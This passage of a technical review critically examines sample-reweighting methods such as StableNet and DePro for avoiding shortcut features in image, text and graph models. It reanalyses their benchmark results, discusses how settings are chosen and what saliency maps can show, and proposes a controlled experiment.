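The results don't show that the weights removed a shortcut, because the scores would be the same if unequal weights helped for some more general reason. In the unbalanced setting, each class makes up a similar share of every source domain, so knowing that an image is a sketch hardly helps to predict its label. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to subtle correlations between relevant and irrelevant features, but they infer these correlations from the gain itself.

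StableNet's gain over ResNet-18 was largest under the strongest imbalance between domains, but otherwise it did not fall as the domains became more even. On PACS, the gain was 6.7 points at 5:1:1, 4.4 at 3:1:1, 4.9 at 2:1:1 and 4.8 in the classic setting. On VLCS, it was 6.5, 3.4, 3.8 and 5.2 points. If the weights mainly corrected the imbalance, the gain should grow with it, and these results only partly fit that pattern. Zhang and colleagues write that StableNet beat every competitor on all VLCS targets at 3:1:1, but in their table three competitors beat it on the Pascal target, where it scored 63.65% and RSC scored 65.32%.

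In the flexible setting, the gain on PACS even rose as the domains became more equal, from 6.1 points at 5:1:1 to 13.3 at 1:1:1. Equal domains do not remove the shortcut, because each class is tested in a style that its training images lack. If the training data contain sketches of horses but none of dogs, a network can learn to treat sketched lines as evidence against "dog", and it is then tested on sketched dogs. But sample weights cannot add the missing sketches of dogs to the training data.

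Results at these ratios are hard to compare because Zhang and colleagues drew the target domain for each class at random. On VLCS, the plain network's accuracy was 76% at 3:1:1, 36% at 2:1:1 and 64% at 1:1:1, so the tests differed in difficulty for reasons other than the ratio. DG-MMLD came close to StableNet in several tests. On PACS at 1:1:1, for example, it scored 57.07% against StableNet's 57.41%.

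### A shortcut of adjustable strength

The MNIST-M experiment is the best evidence for StableNet because it varies the strength of the shortcut. Each digit had a dominant background that appeared in between 50% and 95% of its training images. In the test, that background appeared behind a different digit. In a control version, every digit had random backgrounds. The plain model was a small network with four convolutional layers.

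The last column divides StableNet's gain by the accuracy that the plain network lost compared with random backgrounds.

| Dominant background | Plain network | StableNet | Gain in points | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 96.93% | 97.35% | 0.4 | – |
| 50% | 93.76% | 95.33% | 1.6 | 50% |
| 60% | 91.93% | 93.49% | 1.6 | 31% |
| 70% | 88.13% | 91.24% | 3.1 | 35% |
| 80% | 81.48% | 87.04% | 5.6 | 36% |
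| 90% | 68.43% | 75.69% | 7.3 | 25% |
| 95% | 66.11% | 75.46% | 9.4 | 30% |

StableNet's gain nearly vanishes without a shortcut and grows as the shortcut gets stronger, as one would expect if the weights weakened the shortcut. But StableNet recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy at most strengths, so the weights did not come close to removing the shortcut. StableNet also wasn't always the best method, since DG-MMLD beat it at 80% with 88.44%.

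Zhang and colleagues report dividing 200 background photographs into ten groups and giving each digit its own group for training. Every training background therefore appears with only one digit, so no weights can make background and digit independent. Weights can still make the dominant background count less and the other 19 in its group count more, so that the network has to memorise many backgrounds to use the shortcut. The theory would get a fairer test if every background appeared at least occasionally with every digit.

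It is hard to find a re-run of StableNet's experiments by another group or a comparison on current pretrained networks, although some may exist. A re-run would be useful because StableNet's settings are so hard to tune. The benchmark scores are dated, since they come from a ResNet-18 and an even smaller network. Sample weights can add less to larger pretrained networks with a refitted last layer.

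### Text and graphs

Dou, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Decorrelate Irrelevant, Purify Relevant*, applied StableNet's weights and random cosines to the language model BERT. Their method, DePro, adds a second part, purification, which finds the words that matter most for the prediction and trains the model to keep information about them in its representation of the whole text.

One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the training set, MNLI, when two sentences share many words, one is often labelled as following from the other, so BERT learns to rely on overlap. In the test set, HANS, overlap is misleading. The other task was to check a claim against a document. The training data came from FEVER, and the test data were two versions of FEVER Symmetric, which removes wording in the claims that gives away the answer.

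| Model | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.3% | 61.1% | 85.4% | 55.2% | 63.2% |
| Purification only | 84.7% | 63.2% | 85.9% | 57.5% | 65.2% |
| Weights only | 82.6% | 68.7% | 83.6% | 64.3% | 67.9% |
| Both (DePro) | 83.2% | 70.3% | 84.5% | 65.2% | 69.2% |

The weights-only row isolates the effect of the weights better than the image benchmarks do. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points on HANS and by 9.1 and 4.7 points on the two versions of FEVER Symmetric, but fell by less than two points on data like the training set. This pattern is typical when a model stops relying on a shortcut. The gain was only 1.2 points on MNLI-hard, another test set that removes some of the shortcuts in MNLI.

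Replacing the weights with a β-VAE, a disentangling model, gave 67.3% on HANS, three points below the full method. MoCaD, which adjusts for bias in two separate stages, did about as well as DePro, with 70.0% on HANS and 65.7% and 69.0% on FEVER Symmetric.

The results are averages over five random seeds. Dou and colleagues say results vary widely between seeds but do not report the spread. For each shifted test set, they also separately chose the number of random cosines and the share of words to keep. The models tested on the two versions of FEVER Symmetric were trained on the same data, so someone with only that data could not have known to use different settings for each version.

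It is also doubtful that the weights made BERT's features independent. DePro uses the covariance formula printed in StableNet, which counts each weight twice, and trains on batches of 32 texts. BERT's representation has 768 features, which form 294,528 pairs, far too many for 32 weights to balance at once. The average dependence between features fell during training, while it barely changed in ordinary BERT. But without the effective sample size, it is impossible to tell whether it fell only because the weighting relied on fewer texts.

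*Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning* mentions StableGNN, which decorrelates the features that graph neural networks learn from graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes. Later work on graphs has mostly compared other kinds of methods. *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests EQuAD against many other methods, none of which learns sample weights to make features independent. EQuAD first learns the shortcut features without labels and then trains a new network to avoid them.

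Their results still show why a test needs a condition without any shortcut. In one artificial data set with three classes, a small motif determines a graph's label, and the rest of the graph matches the label with a chosen frequency. At a frequency of 0.33, the rest of the graph predicts the label no better than a guess, yet EQuAD already scored 74.6% against 53.4% for ordinary training. At 0.90, its lead was about the same, with 69.5% against 49.4%. Most of this lead therefore comes from something other than removing that shortcut.

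On a second data set, the lead grew from 7 to 29 points as the shortcut became more informative than the stable feature. That data set is outside the scope of input-based weights because its shortcut contains information about the label that the stable feature lacks.

### Choosing settings without target labels

Every method here has settings to choose, and the obvious way of choosing them, by validation on held-out source data, can undo the benefit of weighting. Suppose there are two classifiers for the cow photographs, where shape and background agree 90% of the time and 10% of the labels are wrong. The first uses only the background, and its error on held-out source data is 18%. The second uses only the shape but misreads it in 20% of photographs, so its error is 26%. The first therefore gets chosen, although its error would be 82% if the link between animal and background reversed.

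Kuang and colleagues define two quantities that address this. For a set of environments $\mathcal E$, the average error is the mean of the errors $\text{Err}_e$ in each environment, and the stability error is their standard deviation:

$$\text{Avg}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e}\text{Err}_e,\qquad \text{Stab}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|-1}\sum_{e}\big(\text{Err}_e-\text{Avg}\big)^2}.$$

To tune DGBR without target data, they resample the validation data into several sets and choose the settings with the lowest $\text{Avg}+5\,\text{Stab}$.

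The large coefficient on the spread can change which classifier scores better. In a hypothetical example, shape and background agree 95%, 90% and 85% of the time in three resampled sets of photographs. The background classifier has errors of 14%, 18% and 22%, which average 18% with a spread of 4 points. It beats the shape classifier in all three sets, and it stays ahead when the spread is added to the average once, at 22% against 26%. Adding the spread five times raises its score to 38%, and the shape classifier wins.

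The resampling has to change how often animal and background agree. Random draws would keep the agreement near 90% in every set, so the spread would reflect only chance. With a list of binary features, the resampling can vary how often each pair occurs together, but with images it requires some idea of what to vary. The coefficient of five is also a judgement, because source data cannot show how far the target will differ.

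An alternative is to compute independence weights for the validation data too and choose the settings with the lowest weighted error. With weights of 0.556 and 5, the background classifier's error on the cow photographs would be 50%, while the shape classifier's would stay at 26%. However, this check shares the method's weaknesses. If the features mix shape and background, the validation weights will be wrong in the same way as the training weights.

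Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) studied the effect of such choices in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They re-implemented many methods designed for new domains and tuned each with the same search over settings. Ordinary training, tuned the same way, did about as well as the best of them. They argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that anyone who chooses them by accuracy on the target should say so.

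Their result is a reason for caution about gains over a plain network, including StableNet's gain of about five points on the classic benchmarks. Part of such a gain may disappear once the plain network gets the same tuning. The MNIST-M gain is harder to attribute to tuning, because it changed with the strength of the shortcut. But tuning can matter more when the shortcut is strong, so a careful comparison would retune both networks at each strength.

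### What heatmaps can show

Both image papers also present heatmaps as evidence. A heatmap marks the parts of an image that influence a network's prediction. If a network doesn't use the shortcut, its heatmap should highlight the animal rather than the grass.

Moraffah and colleagues compared heatmaps from DCDAN and ResNet-50 with the regions that people had marked, in photographs of single objects, as justifying the answer to a question about the image. They computed the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a standard technique, reduced each one to a 14 by 14 grid, and correlated its ranking of the cells with the human ranking. The correlation was 0.450 for DCDAN and 0.408 for ResNet-50.

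The comparison between DCDAN and the ResNet-50 is unfair because DCDAN had been fine-tuned on single-object images from ImageNet, while the ResNet-50 was only pretrained. That extra training could draw any network's heatmap towards the object. The right comparison would have been a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the same images with equal weights. It would also be useful to compare against a fixed bright spot in the middle of every image, since photographers tend to centre their subject. The difference of 0.042 has no confidence interval.

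For a few example images, Zhang and colleagues compute how strongly the predicted class score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. In an ordinary ResNet-18, the score responds to pixels of both the dog and the water, while in StableNet it responds mostly to those of the dog. An earlier study had found that this technique's results depend on what the network has learned and not only on its architecture. Zhang and colleagues give no summary number for this comparison, and a few examples cannot show how often the pattern occurs.

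Even an accurate saliency map can give the wrong impression of how much the background matters. Suppose an image has 100 pixels of cow and 900 of grass, and the score changes by 0.05 per unit of brightness in a cow pixel and by 0.01 in a grass pixel. Each cow pixel is then five times as bright on the map as each grass pixel. But changing every cow pixel by one unit shifts the score by 5, while changing every grass pixel by one unit shifts it by 9.

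A heatmap also shows which parts of an image affect the network's output, but not which property of those parts the network uses. If digits have different colours, the heatmap will highlight the digit whether the network relies on colour or shape. On a chest X-ray, a network that detects the patient's sex might highlight much the same area as one that detects pneumonia. A bright spot on the marker in the corner of an X-ray is therefore a good reason to look further, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the network isn't using a shortcut.

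Researchers can directly test whether a model relies on the background by replacing it. For example, they can paste the same cow onto grass and sand and measure how much the prediction changes. Chew and Wang ran a similar test with pictures joined from two halves. Pasting requires an outline of the animal, but a few hundred images are enough.

### A minimal convincing test

A convincing experiment would vary the strength of the shortcut and hold everything else constant. One could paste two kinds of animals onto photographs of grass and sand and label each image by its animal, so that the label depends only on the stable feature, the animal's shape. Each animal would appear on its assigned background in 50%, 70%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the 20,000 training images. Even at 99%, 200 images would show an animal on the other background, and weighting the images to full balance would leave an effective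 sample size of about 800. The test set would contain all four combinations of animal and background equally often, and the experimenter would report accuracy separately for each.

Five versions of the same network would train on these data:

1. with equal weights;
2. with learned weights;
3. with the learned weights shuffled at random among the images of each batch;
4. with the four-cell weights from counting;
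5. with equal weights, followed by a refitted last layer.

Shuffling the weights keeps them just as unequal but breaks their connection with the images. This matters because unequal weights add noise to training, and noise alone sometimes improves a network. The counted weights show how well this network can do with the right weights. The refitted last layer shows how much a modest amount of extra labelling would help.

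| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Learned weights help as much at 50% agreement as at 95% | a general benefit, unrelated to the shortcut |
| Shuffled weights help as much as learned ones | the noise helps, not the choice of images |
| Learned weights help more as agreement rises, and shuffled ones do not | the weights weaken the shortcut |
| Counted weights help, but learned ones do not | the method finds the wrong weights, perhaps because the features mix shape and background |
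| Even counted weights do not help | the network fits all the images and ignores the weights, or the rare images are too few |

Each version should get the same number of tuning trials, and the experimenter should choose the settings using only source data and fix them before looking at the test set. Ten random seeds would be better than three. If the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of two points across seeds, five seeds give a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.5 points, and ten give about ±1.4. Both versions should use the same seeds, data and starting parameters so that the experimenter can compare them run by run.

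*Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows the benefit of this pairing. Its method, ECTR, gives more weight to difficult examples within each environment, which is a different aim from independence. On the paper's hardest artificial data, accuracy in the worst environment over five seeds was 42.3% for ECTR (standard deviation 22 points) and 39.9% for a competitor, RDM (standard deviation 24 points). The methods can't be told apart from these figures alone, but ECTR had higher overall test accuracy in all five matched pairs, by an average of 2.3 points.

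Their experiments are also worth copying for using three levels of difficulty, choosing the settings on one seed and keeping them for all five, and reporting the effective sample size next to the accuracy. In the hardest case, the full method reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.4% with an effective sample size of 70% of the data. A version that used the weights for prediction but not for its invariance penalty reached 60.5%, with an effective sample size of only 8%. The paper cites StableNet as related work but does not list it among the methods compared.

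Another test deliberately flipped some training labels and measured how much weight the mislabelled samples received. On CelebA with 10% of the labels flipped, ECTR gave these samples about 10% of the total weight, while two simpler rules that favour samples with a large loss gave them twice as much. The same test would be useful for DGBR and DCDAN, where the classification loss influences the weights. StableNet should give mislabelled samples a share roughly proportional to their number, unless the network has begun to memorise the wrong labels and its features reflect them.

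The experiment should include both a small network trained from scratch and at least one current pretrained network. The small network makes several hundred runs practical and can be used to test whether the mechanism works at all. Using the pretrained network tests whether learned weights still help when the features are already good, which means they have to outperform refitting the last layer.
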